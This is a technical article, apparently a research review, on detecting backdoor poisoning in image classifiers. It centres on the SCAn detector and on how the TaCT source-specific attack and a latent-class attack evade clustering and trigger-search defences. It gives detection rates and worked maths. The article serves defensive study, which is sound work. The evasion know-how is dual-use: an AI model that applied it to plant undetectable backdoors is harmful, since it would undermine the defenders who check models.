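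**Spectral Signatures** is the fifth detector. Tang and colleagues state that TaCT defeats it too because it resembles Activation Clustering, but they give no figures. Qi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support the claim. The method removed 62.9% of the attack images, but the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time after retraining, so the remaining 55 or so images were enough to plant the backdoor again.

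On GTSRB, Qi and colleagues found that Spectral Signatures removed 97.5% of the attack images while Activation Clustering removed none. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' assumption that the two methods fail together. But Spectral Signatures also removed 17.8% of the clean training images. It removes the same number of images from every class, however small the class is, so it could have caught most of the poison even if its ranking was inaccurate.

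Methods outside this group also performed poorly against TaCT. Tang and colleagues tested ABS, which looks for a single neuron that responds strongly to a trigger. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 64.3% of clean models at a threshold that caught 95% of the backdoored ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that a conditional backdoor involves several neurons, each of which also responds to features of the source class. Two other methods try to remove backdoors rather than detect them. In 100 experiments, one lowered the average attack success rate only from 76% to 74%, and the other only from 98% to 92%.

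*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) likewise describes most countermeasures as ineffective against source-specific backdoors. It does not test this claim, because its experiments are deliberately limited to the attacks each defence was designed for, which are source-agnostic backdoors with a small fixed patch.

### Whether the two groups really merge

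Tang and colleagues sometimes describe the poisoned and clean representations under TaCT as indistinguishable, but in their abstract they more carefully call them "less distinguishable". Their visual evidence is a pair of plots of the target class along its first two principal components. The poisoned and clean images form separate groups when the attack omits cover images but mingle when it includes them.

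Two groups can overlap in such a plot and still be far apart in the full space, as in the small example from the first section. The GTSRB representations have 512 dimensions, and the plot shows the two in which the class varies most. Ordinary differences between signs, such as lighting and angle, may account for most of that variation. Activation Clustering keeps ten dimensions instead of two, but those ten can also fail to separate the groups.

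Qi and colleagues dispute that the groups of poisoned and clean images merge. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training images), then plotted the target class with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. They report that under TaCT there was still "a notable separation" between poisoned and clean images.

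A t-SNE plot can exaggerate gaps, but Qi and colleagues also measured the separation with a silhouette score, using the true division into poisoned and clean images rather than the clusters that k-means finds. The score was 0.47 for an ordinary patch trigger and 0.29 for TaCT, so TaCT brings the two groups closer together. But a faint overlay with no cover images scored slightly lower than TaCT, at 0.26.

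Data augmentation is a less certain explanation for the disagreement. Qi and colleagues used a different dataset, network and kind of plot from Tang and colleagues, and far fewer poisoned images, and any of these differences could matter. They say that augmentation can change detection results significantly, so they trained networks with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the detector. Their removal rates therefore do not show how much augmentation contributed. A comparison that changed only the augmentation would settle the question.

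There is stronger evidence that the groups remain distinct. In the GTSRB experiment by Tang and colleagues where Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes, their own detector, SCAn, wrongly flagged 0.15% at the same TPR. Both methods use representations from the last hidden layer, so those representations must have contained a usable difference that k-means missed. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that SCAn and SPECTRE, a later detector that also analyses representations, each removed every TaCT attack image.

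Their GTSRB results are a reason not to generalise from this. When attack images made up only 0.3% of the training set, instead of the 2% that Tang and colleagues used, SCAn and SPECTRE removed none of them. The experiment does not establish whether the detectors failed because the groups had merged or because there were too few poisoned images to detect.

TaCT is therefore a strong reason to doubt tests that rely on a trigger working on any image, and clustering that examines one class in isolation. Other analyses of representations may still work, because a conditional backdoor can make the poisoned group harder to see without making it disappear. TaCT changes the target class but has little effect on how images vary within the other classes, so a defender can learn ordinary variation from those classes and use it to look for the poisoned group.

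## Separating class identity from variation within the class

To learn ordinary variation from the other classes, SCAn first divides every representation into a part that the whole class shares and a part that belongs to the single image. For an image $x$ with label $t$, Tang and colleagues write

$$r = R(x) = \mu_t + \varepsilon .$$

The identity component $\mu_t$ is the same for all images of class $t$. The variation component $\varepsilon$ covers whatever differs between them, such as lighting, angle or facial expression. For example, a stop sign and a speed-limit sign photographed at dusk have different identity components, but their variation components include a similar shift for the dim light.

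The model treats the two components as independent of each other and gives each a normal distribution:

$$\mu \sim N(0, S_\mu), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, S_\varepsilon).$$

$N(0,S)$ is a Gaussian distribution, the cigar-shaped cloud described earlier, with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. The matrix $S_\mu$ describes how far apart the classes lie, and $S_\varepsilon$ describes how widely the images of one class scatter around their shared identity. The defender must first subtract the average of all representations from each one to make the mean zero.

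Tang and colleagues assume that $S_\varepsilon$ is the same for every class, which they call universal variation. The defender can therefore measure ordinary scatter in some classes and apply the result to a class under suspicion. If an attacker has poisoned that class, its clean images have one identity, $\mu_1$, and its attack images have another, $\mu_2$. SCAn then tests whether two identities describe the class better than one.

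### A model of faces

Tang and colleagues took this model from face recognition, where each class is a person and the class identity is who that person is. *A Unified Framework for Subspace Face Recognition* (Wang and Tang, 2004) describes the difference between two photographs as the sum of an intrinsic difference (different people), a transformation difference (expression, lighting) and noise. Two photographs of one person differ only by transformation and noise. The 2004 paper splits the difference between two images, although Tang and colleagues summarise it as splitting a single image into three parts.

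Wang and Tang's experiments show why it helps to know how photographs of the same person ordinarily vary. They matched photographs of 700 people against a second photograph of each. Comparing the images directly identified 84.1% correctly. A method that learned how photographs of the same person differ, and gave those differences less weight, identified about 93%. When they kept the method but replaced Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance in its main step, that step became less accurate than plain principal components. So most of the gain came from measuring each difference relative to the normal spread in its direction.

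In *Bayesian Face Revisited*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2012) modeled single faces instead of the differences between them and dropped the noise term, which gives the equation $\mu + \varepsilon$ that SCAn uses. They stopped using differences because subtracting one face from another loses information. A method that keeps only the difference cannot distinguish two pairs of faces that have the same difference but lie in separate parts of the space. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, they compared how probable the pair is if both faces share a single $\mu$ with how probable it is if each has its own. This method reached 92.4% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs. SCAn makes much the same comparison for all the images in a class at once.

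The model is also closely related to linear discriminant analysis, a much older method for finding the directions that best separate known classes. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction $w$ that maximises

$$\frac{w^{\top} S_b\, w}{w^{\top} S_w\, w},$$

where $S_b$ measures the scatter of the class averages and $S_w$ the scatter of images around their own class average, added up over all classes. Pooling the scatter in this way makes sense if the classes have roughly the same spread, so universal variation is a familiar assumption under a new name.

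The two approaches differ in how many directions they keep. Chen, Cao and colleagues found that linear discriminant analysis worked best on their face data with about 100 directions and got worse with more, while their own model made good use of 2,000. The same was true of probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, a relative of their model that has a separate noise term. Keeping all the directions probably helps a defender, because a trigger need not move an image along one of the few directions that best separate the classes.

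SCAn has no noise term either. Tang and colleagues assume that a well-trained network has removed most of the noise by its last hidden layer. They expect variation within the class to survive there, although it does not help with classification, because it recurs throughout the training data.

### Estimating the components

The defender can observe $r$ but not $\mu$ or $\varepsilon$, and knows neither covariance matrix. With the matrices, it would be easy to estimate the components, and with the components it would be easy to estimate the matrices. Expectation-maximization, usually shortened to EM, handles such problems by alternating between the two. SCAn runs a version of it on the clean reference set:

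1. Start with any two valid covariance matrices. Random ones will do.
2. For each class, compute the expected identity and the expected variation of each image, taking the current matrices as correct.
3. Replace $S_\mu$ with the covariance of the estimated identities and $S_\varepsilon$ with the covariance of the estimated variations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrices stop changing.

Step 2 uses the fact that images of one class have the same identity. Under the model, the covariance between the representations of two such images is $S_\mu$, and the covariance of one representation with itself is $S_\mu + S_\varepsilon$. For a class of $m$ images, these blocks make up one large matrix $\Sigma_r$, whose block in row $i$ and column $j$ is

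$$(\Sigma_r)_{ij} = \begin{cases} S_\mu+S_\varepsilon & \text{if } i=j, \\ S_\mu & \text{if } i\neq j. \end{cases}$$

The expected identity depends on the inverse of this matrix, which looks hopeless at first. A class of 900 images with 512 numbers each gives a matrix with 460,800 rows. But the blocks repeat, and the inverse repeats in the same pattern, with $F+G$ on the diagonal and $G$ everywhere else, where

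$$F = S_\varepsilon^{-1}, \qquad G = -(mS_\mu+S_\varepsilon)^{-1}S_\mu S_\varepsilon^{-1}.$$

The program therefore only has to invert matrices with 512 rows. Tang and colleagues give the resulting estimates as

$$\hat\mu=\sum_{i=1}^{m}S_\mu(F+mG)\,r_i, \qquad \hat\varepsilon_j=r_j-\hat\mu .$$

Substituting $F$ and $G$ makes the first one much easier to read:

$$\hat\mu = S_\mu\left(S_\mu+\tfrac{1}{m}S_\varepsilon\right)^{-1}\bar r,$$

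where $\bar r$ is the average representation of the class. The estimated identity is the class average, pulled towards zero.

(Chen, Cao and colleagues derive the shortcut in their *Supplemental material for "Bayesian Face Revisited"* (2012), but it prints $m+1$ where $m$ belongs. Anyone who writes a program from the supplement should correct this.)

One dimension is enough to see the pull. Let $S_\mu = 9$ and $S_\varepsilon = 1$, so that classes differ much more than images within a class, and take five images with an average of 2.0. Then

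$$\hat\mu = \frac{9}{9+\tfrac15}\times 2.0 = \frac{45}{46}\times 2.0 = 1.957 .$$

The misprinted formula would give 1.636. If the five images are at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, their estimated variations are −0.957, −0.957, 0.043, 1.043 and 1.043. These average 0.043 rather than zero because the model attributes a little of the class's position to chance.

Fewer images give a stronger pull:

| Images in the class | Share of the average kept | Estimated identity |
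|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/10 | 1.800 |
| 2 | 18/19 | 1.895 |
| 5 | 45/46 | 1.957 |
| 20 | 180/181 | 1.989 |
| 900 | 8100/8101 | 2.000 |

The average of $m$ images differs from the true identity by a random error with variance $S_\varepsilon/m$. With a single image, part of the distance from zero may well be due to the lighting that day, and the estimate allows for this. With 900 images the error is almost zero, so for a typical GTSRB class the estimated identity is practically the class average. The correction matters for small classes and for small groups of suspected poison within a class. Its size also depends on the ratio of the two variances. If they were swapped, with $S_\mu = 1$ and $S_\varepsilon = 9$, the same five images would give an estimate of 0.714.

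In several dimensions, the pull toward zero differs by direction. Suppose within-class variation has variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another, while identities have variance 9 along both. The identity estimated from a single image then keeps half of the image's distance from zero along the first axis and nine tenths along the second. The estimate keeps more of a displacement in directions where images of the same class vary little.

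### How the update differs from full EM

Step 3 above takes a shortcut. It treats the estimated identities as if they were the true ones, although each of them is uncertain. In the example with five images, the identity has a remaining variance of

$$\frac{S_\mu S_\varepsilon}{mS_\mu+S_\varepsilon}=\frac{9}{46}=0.196 .$$

Full EM adds this uncertainty back when it updates the matrices. It sets $S_\mu$ to the average of $\hat\mu\hat\mu^{\top}$ plus the remaining covariance, and updates $S_\varepsilon$ the same way. SCAn leaves out the covariance term, as do Chen, Cao and colleagues, who call their procedure "EM-like".

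The omission makes both matrices too small. For example, suppose the data has many classes with five images each, a between-class variance of 9 and a within-class variance of 1. Full EM, started from these values, does not change them. The shortcut lowers them to about 8.80 and 0.80 in the first round and eventually settles near 8.88 and 0.80. The relative error in $S_\varepsilon$ is roughly $1/m$ for $m$ images per class, or about 20% for five images and 1% for a hundred.

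This is probably a minor fault for SCAn, because SCAn compares classes with each other. If $S_\varepsilon$ is too small by the same factor in all directions, every Mahalanobis distance grows by the same factor in every class. But dropping the extra term also loses full EM's guarantee that a round never makes the data less probable under the model.

In practice, the starting point seems to hardly matter. Chen, Cao and colleagues started the procedure from sensible matrices, from random ones and from one of each, and accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild was 89.3% or 89.4% every time. Using the ordinary between-class and within-class matrices with no iteration gave 87.8%, so iterating added about one and a half percentage points, at least on faces.

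Chen, Cao and colleagues wanted training data with many people and many photographs of each. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, 4,069 of the 5,749 people appear only once, and a single photograph cannot show how much a person's appearance varies. They therefore collected 99,773 images of 2,995 people, most of whom have more than 15 images each.

A defender faces the same two requirements. CIFAR-10 has many images per class but only ten classes, and ten identities are too few to describe how identities vary in a space with hundreds of dimensions. $S_\varepsilon$ is easier to estimate because images from all classes contribute to it. Even so, 1% of GTSRB is only 392 images, too few for an invertible matrix in 512 dimensions, so the program has to alter the matrix slightly, for example by adding a small constant along its diagonal.

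The reference images must also vary as much as the training images. If the defender's staff took them all on one sunny afternoon, $S_\varepsilon$ would be too small, and ordinary rainy-day images would look like outliers. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) finds it slightly contradictory to require a trusted in-house collection at all, since the attack arises from the defender's use of outside data.

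A defender also cannot reuse the $S_\varepsilon$ matrix from another network. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on GTSRB, changing only the random starting weights. For a typical pair of networks, the difference between the two $S_\varepsilon$ matrices was about as large as the matrices themselves.

### What the other classes add

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows how separating class identity from variation within the class helps a defender. A poisoned group making up 10% of a class raised the class's variance along (1, −1) from 1 to 2.62 and left its variance along (1, 1) at 9.

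A defender who has only this class sees a cloud with variances of 9 and 2.62. These values are not suspicious, because a clean class could also be this wide in its narrower direction. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures have the same limitation, because they use only the spread within each class.

Suppose the defender also has forty clean classes, all with variances close to 9 and 1. A variance of 2.62 along (1, −1) is then more than twice the expected value. The excess variance is also in the direction of the poisoned group, which helps the defender find it.

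An attacker who controls some of the images in one or a few classes can do little to change the estimate of ordinary variation within a class, because that estimate comes from trusted images of all the classes.

A clean class whose images naturally have variances of 9 and 2.62 has exactly the same covariance as the poisoned class, so a defender who looks only at spread would suspect both equally. The argument works only if clean classes have similar spreads.

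### Do the premises hold?

Strictly speaking, no. The useful question is how much it matters, and the answer differs between the three premises.

If a representation is the sum of independent identity and variation terms, dim light must shift a stop sign's representation in the same way, on average, as it shifts a speed-limit sign's. The GTSRB network that Tang and colleagues used cannot satisfy this exactly, because its last hidden layer applies ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. A coordinate that is usually zero for stop signs can hardly vary among them, but it may vary freely among speed-limit signs, where its values are large. The amount of variation therefore depends to some extent on identity.

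Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, object to the additive model for another reason. The model places the whole difference between clean and poisoned images in their identities, so the two groups can differ only in their centres. Ma and colleagues argue that the centres become less informative in a dynamic backdoor, where every image carries its own trigger. Their detector, Beatrix, compares correlations between features instead.

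SCAn's model of a contaminated class also goes slightly beyond Tang and colleagues' stated assumption. They define universal variation as covering uninfected classes and the clean images of the target class, but their equations use the same $S_\varepsilon$ for the attack images. A trigger could easily make those images more or less alike than clean ones.

Normality is the easiest assumption to challenge. Ma and colleagues applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality, to each feature separately. About 60% of the features failed at the 95% confidence level, whereas about 5% would fail by chance if all were normal. The ReLU function alone makes failures likely, because a normal distribution takes negative values and these features cannot. In face recognition, the field the model came from, Lu and Tang (2014) had already objected that a single normal distribution is too simple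 to cover pose, lighting, expression, ageing, make-up and hairstyle.

But with enough images, the Shapiro–Wilk test rejects normality even when the departure is slight, so a failed test does not show how far a feature is from normal. Nor does it show that the detector stops working. If the features of all classes are non-normal in much the same way, every class fits the model somewhat badly, but a contaminated class can still fit noticeably differently from the rest. Tang and colleagues' detection results support the claim that the approximation was good enough to find the attacks they tried, but not their stronger claim that the normal distribution describes representations well.

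Universal variation is the most important premise, because a single clean class with unusual variation is enough to cause a false alarm. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for tasks in which lighting, pose or expression varies in the same way across all labels, and they give faces and traffic signs as examples. The assumption is plausible for both, since any person can smile and any kind of sign can appear in rain.

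The assumption that variation has the same distribution in every class is far less plausible for CIFAR-10, whose classes include birds, frogs, ships and trucks. A bird can perch or fly with its wings spread, but a truck has no equivalent of either pose. Dog breeds also look quite different from one another. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* therefore restricts SCAn to tasks where variation has the same distribution across all labels.

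Yet SCAn did well on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues found that it flagged no clean classes at a threshold that caught 95% of the contaminated ones, for both ordinary backdoors and TaCT. This may be because SCAn's assumption concerns representations rather than images. The network has to learn that a terrier and a greyhound are both dogs, so training may bring their representations close together by the last hidden layer. This explanation fits the earlier experiment in which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged three digits into one class, and clustering separated out the poisoned images but not the individual digits. The poisoned images may also have been so far from the clean ones that unequal spreads made no difference, in which case a weaker attack would be a harder test.

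*PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing detector, did not get such good results with SCAn on poisoned versions of GTSRB and of ILSVRC2012, a large collection of general photographs. SCAn found about as many of the infected classes as the new detector did, but it also flagged many more clean ones. Classes with unequal spreads would produce that pattern. However, universal variation ought to hold for GTSRB, so unequal spreads cannot be the whole explanation unless traffic signs vary less uniformly than they seem to.

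### Two populations without a backdoor

Even among faces, some clean classes fit the model badly. Tang and colleagues ran SCAn on MegaFace, a face dataset with 647,608 people, and found that people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes. This makes sense because such a class contains two kinds of picture, and few other people in the dataset show how much a face changes between infancy and adulthood. Lu and Tang also list ageing among the things that a single normal distribution handles poorly.

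These scores were still well below those of the contaminated classes, so a suitable threshold would separate the two. Tang and colleagues suggest using them to find difficult examples for testing a classifier. But the margin depends on the attack. A small or subtle group of poisoned images could score no higher than a clean class that includes a person's baby photographs, and in a dataset of this size, false alarms on one clean class in a thousand would mean checking about 650 people's images.

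The detector SCR also subtracts ordinary variation from each image. Yang and colleagues, who developed it, similarly point out that a large remainder after this subtraction need not mean poison, since an image may be unusual for legitimate reasons. They therefore look for a shift that many images share. This excludes single odd photographs, but legitimate groups of images, such as baby pictures, could also share a shift.

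An attacker can also create two populations within a class without using a trigger. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) describe an attacker who takes images of something outside the classifier's list of labels and gives them an existing label, so the network learns to treat them as part of that class. The attacker does not alter any images, in training or afterwards. An access-control system could learn in this way to accept an outsider as a member of staff.

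They tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing one class from the list and relabelling all its images as another class. They trained a model for each ordered pair of classes, 90 in total. On average, the models assigned 93.4% of new images from the missing class to the chosen label. Accuracy on the nine remaining classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for models trained without images from the missing class. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.6%.

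Detectors that search for triggers had little to find. Yang, Miller and Kesidis measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing normally scores 0.5. They counted a detection only if the method also named the right label, so guessing would score lower. Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, scored 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 on TinyImageNet. Their own method searches for an input that the network classifies confidently even though the input's representation resembles none of the known classes. It scored 0.89 and 0.77. These figures are rough because there were only ten clean models per dataset for comparison.

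*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers a more general version, in which the attacker adds images from any distribution to the target class. The paper notes that the attacker has a reason to choose images unlike those in the original task, because overlap would reduce the model's accuracy.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis did not test SCAn, and the defender they consider has no access to the training data SCAn needs. In principle, SCAn is well suited to both attacks, because the added images would have their own identity and its model of a contaminated class does not require a trigger. This generality also makes a positive result harder to interpret. As Yang, Miller and Kesidis note, finding a cluster does not establish that it is a meaningful class or that someone mislabelled it. Two identities in one class could result from a backdoor, an attack without a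 trigger, a careless merger of two labels, or a person uploading childhood photographs.

A person has to look at the images to tell these apart. Both a box pasted onto mislabelled stop signs and a baby are easy to recognise. Group size is a less reliable guide. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker added 5,000 images to a class that already had 5,000, so a defender could not have identified the poison as the smaller group.

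## Testing whether a class is one population or two

Once SCAn has an estimate of ordinary variation, $S_\varepsilon$, it splits each class into the two groups that fit best, measures how much better two identities describe the class than one, and compares that improvement with those in the other classes.

### Splitting a class in two

The defender knows neither the two identities nor which images belong to each, so Tang and colleagues again alternate between estimating one and the other:

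1. Assign each image in the class to group 1 or group 2 at random.
2. Estimate the groups' identities, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same formula as for the identity of a whole class.
3. Compute the direction that best separates the groups, $v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$.
4. Put an image in group 1 if $v^{\top}r > t$ and in group 2 otherwise, where $t=\tfrac12\left(\mu_1^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_1-\mu_2^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}\mu_2\right)$.
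5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop changing.

(The published rule has the inequality in step 4 the other way round. Taken literally, it would put each image in the group whose identity is farther away.)

Step 3 comes from linear discriminant analysis, with $S_\varepsilon$ as the spread of both groups. The direction $v$ usually differs from the direction of the line between the two identities. For example, $S_\varepsilon$ could be the covariance matrix from the first section, with variance 5 in each coordinate and covariance 4, and the identities could be at (10, 6) and (13, 6). The line between them is then horizontal, and they are 1.34 standard deviations apart along it. The formula gives a direction proportional to (5, −4), which is close to the narrow axis of the cloud, and they are 2.24 standard deviations apart along that direction.

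Step 4 amounts to assigning each image to the identity with the smaller Mahalanobis distance. If the defender first whitens the representations with $S_\varepsilon$, this becomes Euclidean distance, and the procedure is almost the same as k-means with two clusters. The only difference is that it pulls each identity slightly towards zero, which hardly matters for groups of a hundred images or more. SCAn and Activation Clustering therefore use nearly the same clustering algorithm, but SCAn keeps every dimension and scales the representations using trusted images of all the classes.

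### Measuring the improvement

Any class fits two identities at least as well as one, so the defender has to measure how much better the fit is. Tang and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two models:

$$J_t = 2\log\frac{P(\text{class } t \mid \text{two identities})}{P(\text{class } t \mid \text{one identity})}.$$

Both models use the same $S_\varepsilon$, so most of the normal distribution's formula cancels and only squared Mahalanobis distances remain:

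$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j})^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big].$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the identity of the whole class and $\mu_j$ is the identity of the group that contains the image. Each image contributes its squared distance from $\mu_t$ minus its squared distance from $\mu_j$.

If each identity is simply the average of its images, the sum has a short form:

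$$J = n\,p\,(1-p)\,D^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the class, $p$ is the share in one of the groups and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two averages. $J$ therefore rises with the size of the class and with the square of the distance, and falls if one group is very small.

### A worked example

Take a clean class of 1,000 images, with one number per image, whitened so that the class has mean 0 and variance 1. The best split is at the mean. The upper half then averages 0.80 and the lower half −0.80, because the average distance of a standard normal variable from zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The distance between the halves is 1.60, and

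$$J = 1000\times\tfrac14\times 1.60^2 = 1000\times\tfrac{2}{\pi}\approx 637.$$

The class contains no poison, yet splitting it gives a large $J$.

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 images are poisoned, with the same spread as the clean ones but centred 4 standard deviations away from them. Separating the two groups exactly gives $J = 1000\times0.1\times0.9\times16 = 1{,}440$. The algorithm is not given the true groups, so it places its boundary halfway between the two averages it finds. This gives a slightly higher value of 1,527, which is well above 637.

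The margin narrows quickly at smaller distances. The last column shows how many standard deviations the fitted $J$ lies above that of a clean class. Among clean classes of this size, $J$ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 30.

| Distance of the poisoned group | $J$ for the true split | $J$ for the fitted split | Images in the smaller fitted group | Excess over a clean class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
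| no poison | – | 637 | 500 clean | 0 |
| 2 | 360 | 844 | 95 poisoned, 332 clean | 6.8 |
| 3 | 810 | 1,090 | 99 poisoned, 206 clean | 14.9 |
| 4 | 1,440 | 1,527 | 99 poisoned, 43 clean | 29.3 |

At a distance of 2, separating the poisoned images from the clean ones gives a lower $J$ than cutting a clean class in half. The algorithm gets a higher $J$ by dividing the clean images between the two groups, and more than three quarters of its smaller group is clean. $J$ still rises above 637 because the poisoned images widen the class. SCAn could therefore correctly report that the class is contaminated but identify the poisoned images poorly.

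Poison is also harder to separate when it is rare. For the true split to score higher than a clean class cut in half, the groups must be 2.7 standard deviations apart when 10% of the class is poisoned and 8.0 when 1% is. Even that may not be enough, because the algorithm can stop at a worse split. Suppose ten of the 1,000 images are poisoned and lie 12 standard deviations away, far enough to be obvious on a plot. The true split gives a $J$ of 1,426. But a random start produces two groups with nearly the same average, so the first boundary falls near the middle of the clean images. It then moves only slightly and settles where $J$ is about 860. In one dimension, repeating the random start does not help, because the new groups also have nearly equal averages. The defender could instead start with the most distant images as one of the groups.

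Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, report that SCAn caught a smaller percentage of poisoned images when less of the target class was poisoned. They poisoned MNIST with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger and changed labels, using each of the ten digits in turn as the target. SCAn caught 99.2% of the poisoned images when 9.6% of the target class was poisoned, 69.6% when 5% was, and 20.7% when 2.5% was.

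Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, which raises the scores of clean classes too. A random split of a clean class gives a $J$ of about 512 in 512 dimensions, because the two averages differ by chance in every dimension. Cutting the example's clean class in half along one coordinate gives about 1,148, with 637 from that coordinate and about 1 from each of the others. The fitted split can score even higher, since the algorithm can choose among many directions. The true split for 10% poison at distance 4 averages about 1,952. This is proportionally less far above a clean class's score than in one dimension, so poisoned images may have to lie much farther away than 4 for SCAn to find them.

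### Why Wilks' theorem does not apply

Tang and colleagues use Wilks' theorem to decide how large $J$ must be. The theorem applies when a simple model is a special case of a larger one. Under certain conditions, if the simple model is true and the sample is large, $J$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of extra parameters in the larger model.

The chi-squared approximation fails in the worked example. In one dimension, SCAn's two-population model has one extra parameter, the second mean, so $J$ should approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when the class is clean. Such a variable averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, but the clean class had a $J$ of 637.

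Most of the gap arises because SCAn assigns every image outright to one group. It fits 1,000 group labels as well as two means, and sets each label to make the fit as good as possible. Each added image adds a label, so $J$ grows with the size of the class, whereas Wilks' theorem requires a fixed number of parameters. Counting the labels as parameters does not close the gap, because $k$ would then be about 1,001, which is far from 637.

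A proper mixture model avoids these labels. It treats each image as coming from group 1 with probability $1-\pi$ and from group 2 with probability $\pi$, and adds up the two possibilities:

$$P(r)=(1-\pi)\,N(r\mid\mu_1,S_\varepsilon)+\pi\,N(r\mid\mu_2,S_\varepsilon).$$

This makes a large difference for weak poison. In the example with 10% poison at distance 2, the likelihood ratio computed from this formula averages about 76, while for a clean class it is usually a few units. SCAn's $J$ is 844 for the poisoned class and 637 for a clean one, because outright assignment gives even a clean class a high score and hides part of the evidence.

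Even the proper mixture violates the conditions of Wilks' theorem. First, a two-group model can describe a clean class in more than one way. If the two means are equal, $\pi$ can take any value, and if $\pi$ is zero, $\mu_2$ can take any value. Second, the theorem assumes that the true value of $\pi$ lies strictly inside its permitted range, but zero is the lowest value $\pi$ can have.

The defender can instead get a reference distribution by simulation. They draw artificial clean classes, each the same size as the class under test, from a normal distribution with covariance $S_\varepsilon$, split each one with the same algorithm and record its $J$. A class is suspicious if its $J$ exceeds nearly all the simulated values. This method does not need Wilks' theorem, but it assumes that clean classes are normally distributed, which the previous section showed to be only approximately true.

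### The comparison that does the work

SCAn's errors about the chi-squared distribution turn out to matter little, because it does not use that distribution to decide. Tang and colleagues write that $k$ can reach tens of thousands, which makes an exact probability hard to compute. (Their formulas show only one extra mean, which has 512 entries for GTSRB.) A chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom is close to normal, with mean $k$ and variance $2k$, so they standardise each score:

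$$\bar J_t = \frac{J_t-k}{\sqrt{2k}}.$$

Tang and colleagues then compute the same index that Neural Cleanse applies to trigger sizes. The index $J_t^{*}$ is the distance of $\bar J_t$ from the median score across classes, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD). The factor makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. SCAn reports a class as contaminated if $J^{*}$ exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Tang and colleagues plot $\ln J^{*}$, for which the cut-off is 2.

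The value of $k$ has no effect on the result if it is the same for every class. Subtracting the median removes the $k$ in the numerator, and both the numerator and the MAD contain the same factor $1/\sqrt{2k}$. What remains is

$$J_t^{*}=\frac{\big|J_t-\mathrm{median}(J)\big|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}(J)}.$$

SCAn therefore flags exactly the same classes with $k = 50{,}000$ as with $k = 512$. It works if most classes are clean and clean classes have similar values of $J$, whatever those values are. The last column of the worked example shows what $J^{*}$ would be with many clean classes of 1,000 images each. SCAn would flag the class at distances 3 and 4 but would usually miss it at distance 2, where $J^{*}$ would be 6.8 and the cut-off is 7.39.

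Tang and colleagues claim a confidence above $1-10^{-9}$ for the cut-off. This is cautious for a normal distribution, where a value more than 7.39 standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-13}$. But the scores of clean classes aren't guaranteed to be normally distributed. They depend on how much the classes differ in size and spread, and the face classes with both baby and adult photographs had unusually high scores.

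It is safer to treat 7.39 as a rule of thumb and choose the cut-off from trusted data. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that SCAn flagged about 5% of trusted images. This gave 9.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.46 for a face dataset, both somewhat stricter than the original cut-off.

### Where the comparison breaks down

**Classes of different sizes.** $J$ is a sum over images that is not divided by their number. In the one-dimensional example, a clean class of 3,000 images would have a $J$ of about 1,910, higher than that of the class of 1,000 images with 10% poison at distance 4. A large clean class can therefore look more suspicious than a small contaminated one. An unusually small class can also stand out, because $J^{*}$ uses an absolute value.

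This could also have made some of SCAn's tests too easy. Tang and colleagues report that $J^{*}$ was orders of magnitude higher for target classes than for clean ones. On ILSVRC2012, they added attack images equal to 2% of the training set, or about 25,600 images, while the average class has 1,280. If all the attack images went into one target class, that class became about 21 times the average size, and almost any fitted split would have given a very high $J$. On MegaFace, 2% is about 80,000 images, compared with an average of six per person.

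Dividing $J$ by the number of images would help with large classes, but it overcorrects for small ones. In 512 dimensions, even a random split gives about 0.5 per image in a class of 1,000 and 5.1 per image in a class of 100. Simulating clean classes of the right size corrects for both effects. A defender should also check the code of any implementation for such a correction. BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, includes a reimplementation that lets the user choose the layer and the number of clean images. Its documentation, *detection_pretrain.scan*, lists the same steps as the original but does not mention a correction for class size.

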